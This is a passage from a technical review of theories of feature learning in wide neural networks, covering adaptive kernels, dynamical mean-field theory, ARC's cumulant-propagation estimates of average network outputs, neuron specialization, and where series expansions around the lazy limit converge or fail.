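This is ordinary kernel regression, except that Φ is the feature kernel of the last hidden layer after it has adapted to the data. The vector Φ(x) contains its values between x and the training inputs. Lauditi and colleagues call Φ the adaptive neural Bayesian kernel (aNBK). In a two-layer network, it is the average of φ(hⱼ)φ(hₖ) over neurons with the distribution

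p(h) ∝ exp( −½ hᵀQ⁻¹h + ½ γ0² (δ·φ(h))² ), with δ = (y − f)/σ².

The first term is the Gaussian of the lazy limit. The second gives more weight to neurons whose activations align with the remaining errors. Since δ and Φ depend on each other, they must again be solved for self-consistently.

When φ is linear, the exponent is quadratic, so the distribution is Gaussian with H⁻¹ = Q⁻¹ − γ0² δδᵀ. Setting γ0² = 1/N gives the equation of Seroussi and colleagues, except for its small last term. The two theories describe the same mechanism, with χ playing the role of γ0² δᵀQδ. When φ is nonlinear, the distribution is not Gaussian even at infinite width. Lauditi and colleagues found the predicted non-Gaussian shapes in trained two-layer networks.

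In deeper networks, every layer has a kernel Φ and a second matrix that transmits the influence of the labels from the layers above. The correct kernels are the solution of a min-max problem, with the minimum taken over the kernels and the maximum over the second matrices. The solver alternates gradient steps on the two sets of matrices and estimates the averages over neurons by weighted sampling.

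### A predictor without noise

The other predictor of Lauditi and colleagues describes gradient flow with weight decay but no noise. Here they send the width to infinity first and the training time second. The result is kernel regression with the final NTK, which they call the adaptive neural tangent kernel (aNTK):

f(x) = K(x)ᵀ (K + λκI)⁻¹ y.

Here λ is the strength of the weight decay. The formula applies to networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^κ, such as ReLU networks without biases. Running the DMFT equations with weight decay until the kernels stop changing gives K.

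Weight decay is needed for the final state to depend only on the final kernel, because it makes the influence of the initial weights fade as e^(−λt). Without it, the initial weights keep affecting the output. Lauditi and colleagues trained a two-layer network of width 5,000 on 300 images from two CIFAR-10 classes, and its predictions matched regression with the final kernel only when they used weight decay.

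The way a network is trained can therefore change its kernel even at infinite width. In the linear example of the first section, with γ0 = 1 and a label vector of length one, gradient flow without weight decay brings the kernel to √2 ≈ 1.41 in the label direction. For the noisy equilibrium, Lauditi and colleagues derive a general formula for the kernel's value c in that direction in linear networks. With one hidden layer, as the noise goes to zero, the formula becomes c = 1 + γ0²/c, which gives c ≈ 1.62. With three hidden layers, the values are about 1.38, 1.91 and 2.63 from first to last, because each layer multiplies the value by the same factor, so the last layer adapts most.

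### Tests of the adaptive kernels

On airplane and automobile images from CIFAR-10, both adaptive kernels at γ0 = 0.3 had lower test losses than the lazy kernels once there were enough training examples. Over a range of small training set sizes, the lazy kernels did better because the feature-learning networks overfitted. The predicted losses were close to those of two-layer networks of width 5,000. Lauditi and colleagues also solved the DMFT equations for a two-layer convolutional network. At the same γ0, it outperformed the fully connected network on larger training sets, both in theory and in training.

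The evidence for deeper nonlinear networks is weaker. For a ReLU network with five hidden layers trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 examples, the solver started from the trained network's kernels with some noise added and returned to nearly the same kernels. This shows that the kernels are a stable solution of the equations, but not that the solver would have found them from a starting point chosen without using the trained network.

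Lauditi and colleagues see a clear difference from the lazy prediction in both theory and experiment, whereas Li and Sompolinsky found that the average prediction stays at its lazy value. These findings are compatible because they concern different limits. Under 1/√N scaling with P proportional to N, noiseless linear networks keep the lazy average. At fixed γ0, the kernel changes shape even when P is fixed, and unlike a constant factor, a change of shape does not cancel in the regression formula.

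### Exact steps and closures

The methods differ in what they assume beyond large width:

| Method | Limit | Exact in that limit | What a larger N does not improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMFT of Bordelon and Pehlevan | N → ∞, with P and training time fixed | Independent neurons, fixed kernel paths, response terms | Sampling and time-step errors, which more computation reduces |
| Kernel scaling of Li and Sompolinsky, linear networks | N, P and input dimension → ∞ at fixed ratios | Scale factor u, mean and variance of predictions | No closure needed |
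| The same method for ReLU | None established | Nothing beyond the lazy limit | The heuristic rescaling |
| Kernel adaptation of Seroussi and colleagues | N → ∞ with mean-field scaling | Layers interact only through average kernels | Gaussian preactivations, except in linear networks |
| aNBK of Lauditi and colleagues | Time → ∞, then N → ∞, with P fixed | Kernel regression, non-Gaussian preactivations | Sampling errors; the choice among solutions if there are several |
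| aNTK of Lauditi and colleagues | N → ∞, then time → ∞, with P fixed | Kernel regression with the final NTK | The assumption that training settles at a fixed point |

"Exact" here mostly means exact by the standards of theoretical physics. The derivations assume that a single set of kernels dominates at large N, rather than proving it with error bounds. DMFT has the strongest support because, at γ0 = 1 and in discrete time, it agrees with the limit that Yang and Hu proved by a different method. Seroussi and colleagues leave rigorous proofs to future work, including whether their equations always have a solution and whether it is unique.

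The Gaussian closure is the only step in the table that deliberately replaces a known distribution with a simpler one. It may still have a small parameter, such as one over the input dimension, and Seroussi and colleagues argue this for a network with one hidden layer. For real images, where a few directions dominate the kernel, no such parameter is obviously small.

DMFT and the adaptive kernels of Lauditi and colleagues need no such closure. However, Bordelon and Pehlevan caution that DMFT may break down if the number of examples grows in proportion to the width, or if the training time grows in proportion to the logarithm of the width.

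## Third position: trained networks may have no small parameter

The first two positions disagree about the starting point, but both rely on a small parameter, L/N in one case and 1/N at fixed γ0 in the other. The third position is that after training, neither may work as an expansion parameter. A series in L/N is accurate only if its neglected terms stay small while the weights change, and the mean-field limit applies only if each layer acts through averages over many neurons. Neither condition has to hold after training, even in a wide network.

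The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, provides the clearest example of a width expansion that works before training but loses its justification afterwards. ARC wants to estimate how often a network would do something harmful when such behavior is too rare to show up in tests. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts with the simplest case, a network with random weights.

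### The average output of one particular network

Wu and colleagues study a network with L hidden layers of N ReLU neurons, no biases, and independent Gaussian weights with variance 2/N. They hold the weights fixed and try to find the average output over random Gaussian input vectors from the weights alone. Roberts and Yaida instead hold the inputs fixed and average over random weights, but both approximations consist of a Gaussian plus higher cumulants that shrink with width.

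The usual method is sampling. One run of the network takes about N² operations per layer, and a squared error of ε² requires about 1/ε² runs, so at fixed depth the total is of order N²/ε².

The alternative, cumulant propagation, starts from the cumulants of the input distribution. The covariance is the identity matrix and all other cumulants are zero. It then calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer below, up to order k, without running any inputs through the network.

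Multiplication by the weights is the easy half, because it transforms cumulants exactly. If zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ, the third cumulant of three preactivations is

κ(zₐ, z_b, z_c) = Σᵢⱼₗ Wₐᵢ W_bⱼ W_cₗ κ(xᵢ, xⱼ, xₗ),

and the other orders follow the same pattern. At order r this takes about N^(r+1) operations.

The activation function requires an approximation. Wu and colleagues expand φ in Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials that are uncorrelated under a Gaussian distribution. For two Gaussian preactivations with covariance c, this gives

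Cov(φ(zᵢ), φ(zⱼ)) = bᵢbⱼ c + ½ b′ᵢb′ⱼ c² + …,

where b is the average slope of φ at that neuron and b′ is the average second derivative. Further terms bring in the third and higher cumulants.

In the first hidden layer at width 256, each preactivation has a variance of about 2, and two neurons typically have a covariance of about 2/√256 = 0.125. A ReLU neuron is on half the time, so b = ½ and the first term is 0.031. The second term is 0.0006, or 2% of the first, and it shrinks further as the network gets wider.

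But for a neuron paired with itself, c is 2 at every width. The first term then gives a variance of 0.5, while the true value is 0.68. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate these repeated-neuron terms separately, using one-dimensional integrals. When they removed this step and a related correction, the error no longer decreased with width.

### Why width suppresses the higher cumulants

If the activations xᵢ are independent, only terms with the same neuron in every slot survive in the sum for the third cumulant. There are N such terms, each with three weights of size 1/√N and a random sign, so the sum is about √N × N^(−3/2) = 1/N. At order r the same count gives N^((1−r)/2), so each extra order multiplies the size by 1/√N.

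If the neurons repeat in pairs, as in κ(zₐ, zₐ, z_b, z_b), the weights appear squared, so their signs can't cancel and the cumulant is larger by a factor of √N. In the first position, the same counting of signs made the ddNTKs as large as the dNTK.

Activations in later layers are not independent, but for polynomial activation functions and fixed depth, Wu and colleagues prove that the suppression persists. Tracking cumulants up to order k leaves a mean squared error of order N^(−k) and takes about N^(k+1) operations. (For odd k, the method also needs one summary number from the next order.)

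To reach a given ε², one picks the smallest whole number k for which N^(−k) is below ε². Rounding up to a whole number can increase the computation by a factor of up to N, so this basic version is only guaranteed to match the N²/ε² computation of sampling. Storing the highest-order cumulants as products of smaller arrays saves a factor of N, which brings the computation to order N/ε² if the target ε² is of order 1/N² or smaller.

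In tests with four hidden layers and width 256, the best versions were roughly 10 to 100 times more efficient than sampling, and sometimes more. They kept an advantage across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. With two hidden layers, they were about 1,000 times more efficient. With eight layers, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. In narrow networks, going to higher order could increase the error.

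Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error divided by the output variance is at most a constant times (L/N)^k, where L is depth and N is width. Their measurements at width 256 roughly followed L^k for large L. The ratio L/N, which Roberts and Yaida found by averaging over weights, therefore seems to govern the average over inputs too.

### Random networks at greater depth

ARC acknowledges that its methods "break down as the depth grows", and in 2026 it opened a public competition to improve them. The first phase used networks of width 256 and depth 32. The second used width 1,024 and depth 16, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The competition results below come from participants' own write-ups, and many of the top-ranked participants published nothing.

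| Depth and width | L/N | Cumulant propagation compared with sampling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 256 | 1/64 | about 10 to 100 times better | Wu and colleagues |
| 8 × 256 | 1/32 | worse at fourth order | Wu and colleagues |
| 32 × 256 | 1/8 | little or no advantage | Participants, phase 1 |
| 16 × 1,024 | 1/64 | about 200 times better | Participant, phase 2 |

*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32, where the method also became unstable. Successive doublings of depth multiplied the error by 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8, the last of which exceeds the factor of 8 per doubling given by the conjectured law. The leading published methods evaluate the network on many inputs. One of them, which skye_nygaard (2026) describes in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature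 for White-Box Activation Estimation*, replaces random inputs with a fixed, balanced set of directions. It scored 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ for ordinary sampling (lower is better).

The formula for a single neuron's average still worked at depth 32. In *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, Pepper (2026) inserted the true third and fourth cumulants of single neurons into it, and the error in the last layer fell from about 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁷. But those cumulants are hard to obtain. Carrying the full set of third cumulants through 32 layers would have taken 1.4 to 3.4 times the competition's computing budget. Pepper's partly learned substitute needed less computation, but it had about four times the error of a refined form of sampling that used the same amount of arithmetic.

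Adding more orders does not always improve the estimate either. According to the census, a participant who used exact moments of the last layer found that the estimate improved up to fourth order and then got worse, as expected of an asymptotic series.

For the second phase, *Everything we tried*, by the participant 504aldo, reports a score about 200 times better than sampling, using third cumulants and a simple rule for part of the fourth. The comparison with the earlier tests is only approximate, because the method contains a few constants fitted on eight networks and the score also improves when a method uses less compute. Still, the result supports the view that L/N matters more than depth alone, since the networks were four times as deep as in the four-layer test but had the same L/N.

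A ratio of 1/8 is also higher than 0.1, which Roberts and Yaida give as the upper end for successful networks. The failures at depth 32 are therefore weak evidence against small corrections in networks of ordinary shape. The stronger objection concerns training, and none of these competition networks had been trained.

### What training changes

Higher cumulants are small in a random network because the weights have random signs, which makes many terms cancel. Gradient descent selects weights for their effect on the output, so these cancellations can disappear where they matter most. In ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a companion post to the paper, Wu's coauthors explain that specific higher-order deviations from a Gaussian can become much more important in a trained network. An algorithm that keeps only the lowest orders would miss them.

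For example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let x₃ = x₁x₂. All three means are zero, and so are the covariances between different variables, so the cumulants up to second order are the same as for three independent signs. But the third cumulant κ(x₁, x₂, x₃), which here is the average of x₁x₂x₃, equals 1.

Suppose a ReLU neuron computes max(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2, 0). Its output is 1 when all three signs are positive, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.25. If the inputs were Gaussian with the same means and covariances, the average would be 0.107.

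The example extends to any order. If r signs always multiply to +1, any r − 1 of them are independent, and the lowest cumulant that connects different signs has order r. For any cutoff k, some computation therefore depends on a cumulant of order k + 1. Tracking every cumulant is impractical, because a layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million distinct third-order cumulants and more than 400 billion of sixth order.

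The problem arises even without feature learning. ARC's *Competing with sampling* considers a very wide two-layer network in which only the output weights are trained, so the hidden features stay at their random initial values. ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work in general for this network, because with the worst choice of output weights, the low-order cumulants may not be the largest.

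The argument is that the error bound no longer applies, but the actual error may still be small. In one relevant experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16, using gradient descent on the second-order cumulant estimate of the loss. The student learned well, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary sampled training. Wu and colleagues suggest that the missing guarantee for partly trained networks may explain the gap. They also point to another possible cause, which is that sampling errors tend to average out over many steps, while the bias in the cumulant estimate does not.

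### Advice carried along during training

ARC proposes giving the estimation algorithm extra information, called advice, that identifies which higher-order terms matter. Each gradient step would update the advice along with the weights. A newly initialized network needs no advice, and after each step the advice has to account only for a small change. ARC compares this to a proof by induction in which the result for random networks is the base case.

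The standard that ARC sets for such a method is its *matching sampling principle*. It conjectures that for every network architecture there is an estimator with the following properties:

- It receives the weights and advice no longer than a constant times the number of weights.
- It takes no longer than a constant times 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output, the same as for sampling.
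- It derives its estimate from the structure of the network instead of extrapolating from sampled outputs.

ARC has no formal definition of the last property. The advice could also contain the answer, so ARC splits the input in two and asks for the average over one part when the other part is chosen at random. Short advice then can't list all the answers. A second version of the principle requires that an algorithm can build the advice in parallel with training, using a similar amount of compute.

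For the two-layer network with trained output weights, ARC has part of a solution. The advice consists of arrays of Hermite coefficients that describe the network's output, and ARC believes it can learn them alongside gradient descent. The cumulants of the output are then an infinite sum over ways of combining these arrays. In 2025, ARC was still looking for an efficient way to approximate that sum.

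Another idea, from ARC, is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from some new, structured distribution. This resembles the mean-field limit of the second position, but in that limit the distribution is over neurons. If ARC's idea worked in general, trained networks would again have a small parameter, but each network would need its own starting point. ARC doubts that the idea works exactly as stated.

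### Neurons that specialize

The mean-field limit represents a layer by the distribution of its neurons, which works well if many neurons contribute to each task. But a few neurons can learn one feature while the rest stay nearly random. The output then depends on those few, and averages over the whole layer describe it poorly.

Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, estimate when this happens in Bayesian neural networks. One of their examples is a network with two hidden layers and d-dimensional inputs, under 1/√N scaling. The target is a cubic polynomial of the input's component along a single direction.

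Suppose that M of the N neurons in the second hidden layer specialize in this direction. A random neuron has only about 1/d of its variance along it, so forcing a neuron to follow it is improbable and adds a cost of about d. Each specialized neuron also makes it easier for the output to match the target, and that part of the cost falls as N/M. The total is

E(M) = Md + N/M,

which is smallest at M = √(N/d). With N = 10,000 and d = 100, only ten neurons specialize, at a total cost of about 2,000. If both layers stay lazy, the cost is of order d³, or a million.

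An average over ten random draws typically has an error of about 30%, compared with 1% for 10,000 draws. The fraction of neurons in the layer that specialize, 1/√(Nd), also goes to zero as N grows, so the limiting distribution gives no weight to the specialized neurons that the network depends on.

In experiments on a one-hidden-layer network with a cubic target, the number of specialized neurons grew as √(N/d), as predicted. For a ReLU network trained on parity, the theory predicts a fixed number of specialized neurons, regardless of width.

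How serious this is depends on the scaling. With the smaller output weights of mean-field scaling, the second term in the estimate becomes N²/M and the minimum moves to M = N/√d. When d = 100, a tenth of the neurons then specialize, and averaging works again if the layer is wide. Specialization is therefore mainly a problem for networks under 1/√N scaling and for narrow networks. A later section covers a theorem that tasks learnable at moderate width stay learnable at infinite width under mean-field scaling, though the mechanism can differ between the two widths.

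Width can also change which layer a feature appears in. In the network with two hidden layers, of widths N₁ and N₂, specialization can start in the first layer instead of the second. The penalty for this is about (N₁N₂d)^(1/3), which is smaller than the second layer's √(N₂d) only while N₁ is below about √(N₂d). When Rubin and colleagues widened the first layer in experiments, specialization on the input direction moved to the second layer and the first became nearly lazy. A calculation that starts from one of these arrangements and adds small corrections would not describe the other well.

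### When width, input dimension and data grow together

The amount of data is another reason to doubt that 1/N is the right small parameter. Li and Sompolinsky found effects of order P/N, where P is the number of examples. Dynamical mean-field theory does not capture these effects because it keeps P fixed.

Barbier, Camilli and colleagues went further in a 2025 statistical-physics analysis of multi-layer perceptrons, the fully connected networks discussed throughout. The width N is proportional to the input dimension d, so the number of weights grows as d². The number of examples P also grows as d², which puts the network close to the interpolation point, where it has just enough parameters to fit its data. P/N is then of order N, so neither the lazy limit nor the mean-field limit at fixed P applies.

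The theory covers the favorable case in which the target is a random network of the same architecture and the learner makes optimal use of the data. With enough examples, the neurons of the trained network specialize to match those of the target. Some neurons specialize earlier than others, and shallow layers before deep ones. Practical training algorithms can get stuck in worse solutions, which the theory also predicts.

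These results count against both expansions, but not against every controlled description. When d grows with the ratios held fixed, 1/d is small, and the theory describes that limit. However, its derivation relies on heuristic methods. A real network also has only one width, input dimension and data set, so it is not obvious which ratios to hold fixed. The third position's claim that the two familiar parameters can fail is therefore better supported than its claim that no small parameter exists.

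### Scaling predictions without an error bound

A theory can be useful without a bound on its error. Rubin and colleagues point out that one can know how a quantity scales without being able to calculate it. For example, a change of variables shows that the integral of g(x/P) over all x is proportional to P for any function g with a finite integral.

They apply this idea to the number of examples a network needs. Their measure of success is the alignment A = ⟨f, y⟩/⟨y, y⟩, where the brackets are averages over test inputs, f is the network's output and y is the target. Perfect learning gives A = 1. For a training set of size P, they prove that

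log Prob(A ≥ α after training) < Pk/(2κ) + log Prob(A ≥ α for a random network),

where κ is the noise level and k is the average squared error of random networks on the training data. A random network almost never aligns well with the target, so the last term is very negative. Learning is likely only when P is large enough to offset it, which gives a minimum of roughly

P ≈ (2κ/k) × (−log Prob(A ≥ α for a random network)).

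The probability on the right is usually too hard to calculate, so Rubin and colleagues estimate it by comparing a few patterns for each layer. A layer's neurons can stay random, they can remain Gaussian with more variance along one feature, or some can specialize. The pattern with the lowest penalty gives the predicted mechanism and the scaling of P. The formula Md + N/M above is one such penalty.

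The inequality is rigorous, but the argument as a whole is not. A guaranteed minimum for P requires an underestimate of the lowest cost, and considering only a limited set of patterns can only overestimate it. The rules for how a feature passes from one layer to the next are also heuristic.

In place of an error bound, Rubin and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence:

- For simple convolutional networks, they recover the d^(3/4) scaling that a more detailed theory had already given.
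- For networks with two hidden layers, they predict that P grows in proportion to d when the widths do too. Alignment curves for different sizes fell on a single curve when plotted against P/d.
- For an attention layer, the component of language models that relates words in a text to each other, they predict that P grows as the square root of the context length (the number of positions in the input). The measured curves again coincided after rescaling.

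Such a collapse is a demanding test, because a wrong exponent would separate the curves as the sizes change. It doesn't test the constant in front, so the theory can predict how much more data a larger problem needs but not the exact amount for any one network. The successful cases are also mostly small and use artificial targets. Rubin and colleagues leave features that share neurons, the course of training and strong overfitting to future work.

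### Reading features from the tangent kernel

Another example is the use of the NTK, a tool from the lazy limit, on networks where that limit does not hold. The NTK can be calculated for any trained network, even one that changed a great deal during training. Each of its eigenvectors assigns a number to every input in a data set, as a feature does. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, hypothesizes that the leading eigenvectors correspond to features the network has learned. Lin, who wrote the LessWrong summary of Roberts and Yaida's book as jylin04, notes that the networks are not lazy and calls the hypothesis a "theoretically-motivated empirical conjecture".

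The first test was a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, trained to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 29. Researchers already know that such a network represents a and b by sines and cosines at 14 frequencies and combines them into waves that depend on a + b and a − b. The waves in a, b, a + b and a − b form four families of 28, with one sine and one cosine per frequency.

The kernel's eigenvalues fell into two clear blocks of 56, each the size of two families. The first block matched the waves for a and b, and the second matched those for a + b and a − b. On an overlap scale where 28 is a perfect match, the first block scored 27.5 against the waves for a, and the second scored 26.5 against the waves for a + b. Random vectors scored about 1.8.

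The second block is better evidence of learning than the first. The first was already aligned before training, so its alignment reflects the structure of the task and the network. The second block's overlap was small at the start and grew during training, rising fastest around the onset of grokking, the delayed jump in accuracy on new examples after a network has memorized its training set.

A small transformer solves the same task with only a few frequencies. The leading eigenvectors for several of its layers identified these frequencies, with overlaps of about 3.9 out of 4, compared with about 0.15 for random vectors. The structure of the task alone could not have predicted them, because they vary from one training run to the next.

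Lin then studied Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google. The leading eigenvectors matched grammatical features, such as parts of speech, better than the same number of principal components, which are the directions along which the model's activations vary most.

NTK theory does not imply that the kernel's eigenvectors are meaningful features, so Lin relies on comparisons with known answers, random controls and a competing method. The modular-addition results are the strongest evidence because the true features are known there. For the language model, Lin could check only whether the eigenvectors match grammatical categories, and a match does not prove that the model uses those directions in its computation.

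## Does the expansion around the lazy limit converge when features change a lot?

The third position is that training can push a network outside the range where an expansion in its small parameter works. We can test this completely in one simple network by solving it exactly at any richness γ0, writing out its series around the lazy limit, and comparing the two.

### A network with an exact answer

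Take the one-input linear network from the second position, where γ0 was 1, and let γ0 vary. For the input x = 1 with target y, the output is

f = (1/(γ0 N)) Σᵢ aᵢ wᵢ.

As before, the weights start as independent draws with mean zero and variance one, and the width N is infinite, so the output starts at zero. Under gradient flow with learning rate γ0²N, the weights obey

daᵢ/dt = γ0 Δ wᵢ, dwᵢ/dt = γ0 Δ aᵢ, with Δ = y − f.

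Differentiating the output then gives

df/dt = K Δ, with K = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ² + wᵢ²).

K is the neural tangent kernel with the learning rate included, and it starts at 2. It changes at the speed

dK/dt = (2/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ daᵢ/dt + wᵢ dwᵢ/dt) = (4γ0Δ/N) Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ = 4γ0² f Δ,

because Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ = γ0 N f. Dividing this equation by the one for f removes both the time and the error:

dK/df = 4γ0² f / K, or K dK = 4γ0² f df.

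Integrating from the starting point, where K = 2 and f = 0, gives

K² = 4 + 4γ0² f².

Training ends when f = y, so the final kernel is 2√(1 + γ0²y²). This is twice the hidden-layer kernel from the first section, because the input and output weights contribute equally.

The formula also determines the learning curve, since df/dt = 2√(1 + γ0²f²) (y − f). Bordelon and Pehlevan point out that the error decays exponentially at γ0 = 0, as in any lazy network, and that the curve approaches the S-shape of logistic growth as γ0 increases. When γ0 is large, learning speeds up as the features form.

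### Where the series fails

Write z = γ0²y². The final kernel has the series

2√(1 + z) = 2 + z − z²/4 + z³/8 − 5z⁴/64 + …

The expansion converges when γ0|y| is below 1 and diverges when γ0|y| is above 1. The boundary comes from z = −1, where the slope of the square root is infinite, because a power series converges only as far as the nearest such point in the complex plane. Reaching z = −1 would require an imaginary γ0, which no network has, and the kernel is smooth for all real γ0.

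The table shows the sums for y = 1:

| Terms included | γ0 = 0.5 | γ0 = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy limit only | 2 | 2 |
| Up to γ0² | 2.250 | 6 |
| Up to γ0⁴ | 2.234 | 2 |
| Up to γ0⁶ | 2.236 | 10 |
| Up to γ0⁸ | 2.236 | −10 |
| Exact | 2.236 | 4.472 |

At γ0 = 0.5, two corrections are enough for most purposes. At γ0 = 2, the first correction reduces the error somewhat, but every later one increases it. The last sum makes K negative, which is impossible because K is an average of squares. A negative kernel would also drive the output away from its target.

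Yet the same coefficients give a good answer if we combine them differently. A Padé approximant is a ratio of two polynomials whose own series begins with the known coefficients. For the first three coefficients, 2, 1 and −1/4, it is

(2 + 3z/2) / (1 + z/4).

At γ0 = 2, where z = 4, this equals 8/2 = 4.0. Two more coefficients give 4.4, and another two give 4.46, close to the exact 4.472. Physicists call such methods resummation. But the ratio above levels off at 6 for large z while the true kernel keeps growing, so a richer network needs more coefficients. It can also be hard to tell how far to trust the result without the exact answer for comparison.

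Another remedy is to start from the opposite end. For γ0|y| above 1 we can write the kernel as

2γ0|y| (1 + 1/(2γ0²y²) − 1/(8γ0⁴y⁴) + …),

which gives 4, 4.5 and 4.469 at γ0 = 2. This series converges where the one around the lazy limit diverges.

The failure of the sums at γ0 = 2 therefore shows only that truncating the series doesn't work there. It would take separate evidence to show that a sharp boundary separates rich training from the lazy limit, or that the lazy series contains no information about rich training.

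### Depth shrinks the range

The linear networks of Lauditi and colleagues show how depth changes this picture. Take a network with L hidden layers, orthonormal inputs and a label vector of length one, and train it to the noisy equilibrium described earlier. As the noise goes to zero, the last layer's kernel in the label direction, c, satisfies

c = (1 + γ0²/c)^L.

For small γ0²L, the solution c is about 1 + γ0²L, the lazy value plus its leading correction. For large γ0 at fixed depth, Lauditi and colleagues find that c grows as γ0^(2L/(L+1)). No polynomial in γ0² grows as this fractional power, so every truncation of the expansion must eventually fail. With three hidden layers and γ0 = 10, the exact value of c is about 41, while 1 + γ0²L gives 301.

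The equation also determines where the series stops converging, because two of its solutions for c merge at γ0² = −L^L/(L+1)^(L+1), again at an imaginary γ0. The series therefore converges up to γ0 = 0.5 for one hidden layer, 0.32 for three and 0.19 for ten. For very deep networks, the limit is roughly γ0² = 0.37/L. The limit was 1 in the gradient-flow example but is 0.5 here for one hidden layer, so the range depends on the training method as well as the architecture.

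Lauditi and colleagues also derive the small-γ0 expansion for nonlinear networks. Apart from finite-width fluctuations, its leading term matches the Bayesian correction of Zavatone-Veth, Canatar and colleagues, described under the first position, so the two approaches agree when features change little.

Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the leading correction on a linear network of width 1,000 with five hidden layers, trained on 100 examples at γ0 = 1. The predicted loss curve and kernels both departed from the real ones. DMFT, which keeps all powers of γ0, matched both. When they varied γ0, all the approximations agreed near zero, but only DMFT stayed accurate over a wide range. They also cite earlier research in which leading-order corrections gave wrong predictions for very rich training.

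Going to higher order is harder than the example suggests. The kernels contain only even powers of γ0, because changing the sign of γ0 has the same effect as changing the sign of every initial output weight, and those signs are random. The next correction after γ0² is therefore of order γ0⁴. But even the γ0² term takes a lot of computation for a nonlinear network. With P examples and T time steps, Bordelon and Pehlevan estimate that it takes about P⁴T operations, compared with P³T³ for the full DMFT equations. The full equations take less computation when T is well below √P, which means far fewer than 100 steps for 10,000 examples.

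### From lazy scaling to µP

So far we have treated γ0 as a number we choose, but in practice a scaling rule sets how it changes with width. *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies* (Yaida, 2022) derives a family of such rules that runs continuously from 1/√N scaling to µP.

Yaida begins with two requirements. Signals in the hidden layers must keep a size of order one, and every layer must contribute equally to the NTK. These requirements leave the initial size of the output free, which gives one adjustable exponent s between 0 and 1. Compared with 1/√N scaling, the initial variance of the output weights is smaller by a factor of N^s and the overall learning rate is larger by the same factor. In terms of richness,

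γ0 = N^(−(1−s)/2).

At s = 0 this is 1/√N, and at s = 1 it doesn't depend on width. A negative s would make the initial output grow with width, and an s above 1 would make changes in the kernel grow with width.

The next step is to find how large the corrections are. The dNTK's leading effect is of order L/N for every s. The ddNTKs involve three powers of the learning rate, which add a factor of N^(3s), while the smaller output layer removes N^(2s). Their effect therefore grows by N^s, to

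L/N^(1−s) = γ0²L.

This is the same combination that controlled the deep linear network. For networks with one hidden layer, Yaida shows that the higher differentials of the NTK carry higher powers of this parameter, so it really does order the series. The table gives its size for a network of width 10,000 and depth 10, ignoring constant factors:

| s | Richness γ0 | Expansion parameter L/N^(1−s) | Random variation L/N |
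|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (1/√N scaling) | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.75 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 (µP) | 1 | 10 | 0.001 |

At s = 1, widening the network doesn't shrink the expansion parameter, and Yaida calls the dynamics strongly coupled. The Taylor expansions can no longer be truncated, the equations for all the higher differentials become linked, and solving them requires new methods such as dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT).

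This describes how the terms scale with width and does not prove that the series diverges for every µP network. The solvable example is itself a µP network with γ0 left as an adjustable number, and its series converges for γ0|y| < 1. Under µP, however, making a network wide enough no longer guarantees that the corrections will be small.

The middle of the table supports the first position more. If depth grows as N^(1−s) for some s strictly between 0 and 1, the expansion parameter stays fixed while L/N goes to zero. Features then move by a finite amount, but the random variation between networks disappears. Perturbation theory still works if the parameter's fixed value is small. In the row for s = 0.5, the effect of feature learning is about 100 times larger than L/N, whereas under 1/√N scaling the two are of the same order. Yaida's calculations cover fully connected networks with smooth activations,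 and they show the ordering of the terms beyond the ddNTKs only for one hidden layer.

### Summing a series in time

Resummation is easy when a formula for the kernel is already known. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) applies it to nonlinear training problems without starting from such a formula. The paper expands the average loss in powers of the training time t instead of γ0.

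A model with one weight shows why the sum of such a series can be useful even if the series diverges. Let the output be u², the target zero and the loss u⁴/2. Under gradient flow, q = u² obeys dq/dt = −4q², so

q(t) = q₀/(1 + 4q₀t) = q₀ − 4q₀²t + 16q₀³t² − …

The series diverges once t exceeds 1/(4q₀), although q decays smoothly forever. If u starts as a Gaussian random number and we average the series over it, the coefficients grow as factorials and the series diverges at every positive t. Solving the differential equation before averaging still gives the right answer.

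Yarotsky and colleagues study a much larger problem, in which a model learns to reproduce an array of numbers as a sum of H products of vectors. The array has ν indices, each running from 1 to p. For ν = 2 the task is to reproduce the identity matrix, and for ν = 3 it is closely related to modular addition. They calculate the coefficients of the time series in four steps:

1. Draw each part of the loss as a diagram, with one line for every weight in a product.
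2. For each time derivative, remove one line from each of two diagrams and join the loose ends.
3. Average over the random initial weights by pairing up the lines. Each pairing gives a product of powers of p, H and the initial variance.
4. Keep the products that dominate when p and H are large.

The growth rates of p and H and the size of the initial weights determine which products dominate. Different choices lead to different training regimes, including lazy and mean-field ones. If the initial weights are very large, the target drops out of the leading terms and the model shrinks toward zero for most of training.

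The remaining series often reduces to a partial differential equation that Yarotsky and colleagues can solve exactly. For the matrix problem in which both vectors in each product are the same, they obtain the full loss curve for any joint growth of p and H. Their predictions agree very well with experiments. They also find that models with this symmetry have no lazy limit, so an expansion around that limit is impossible.

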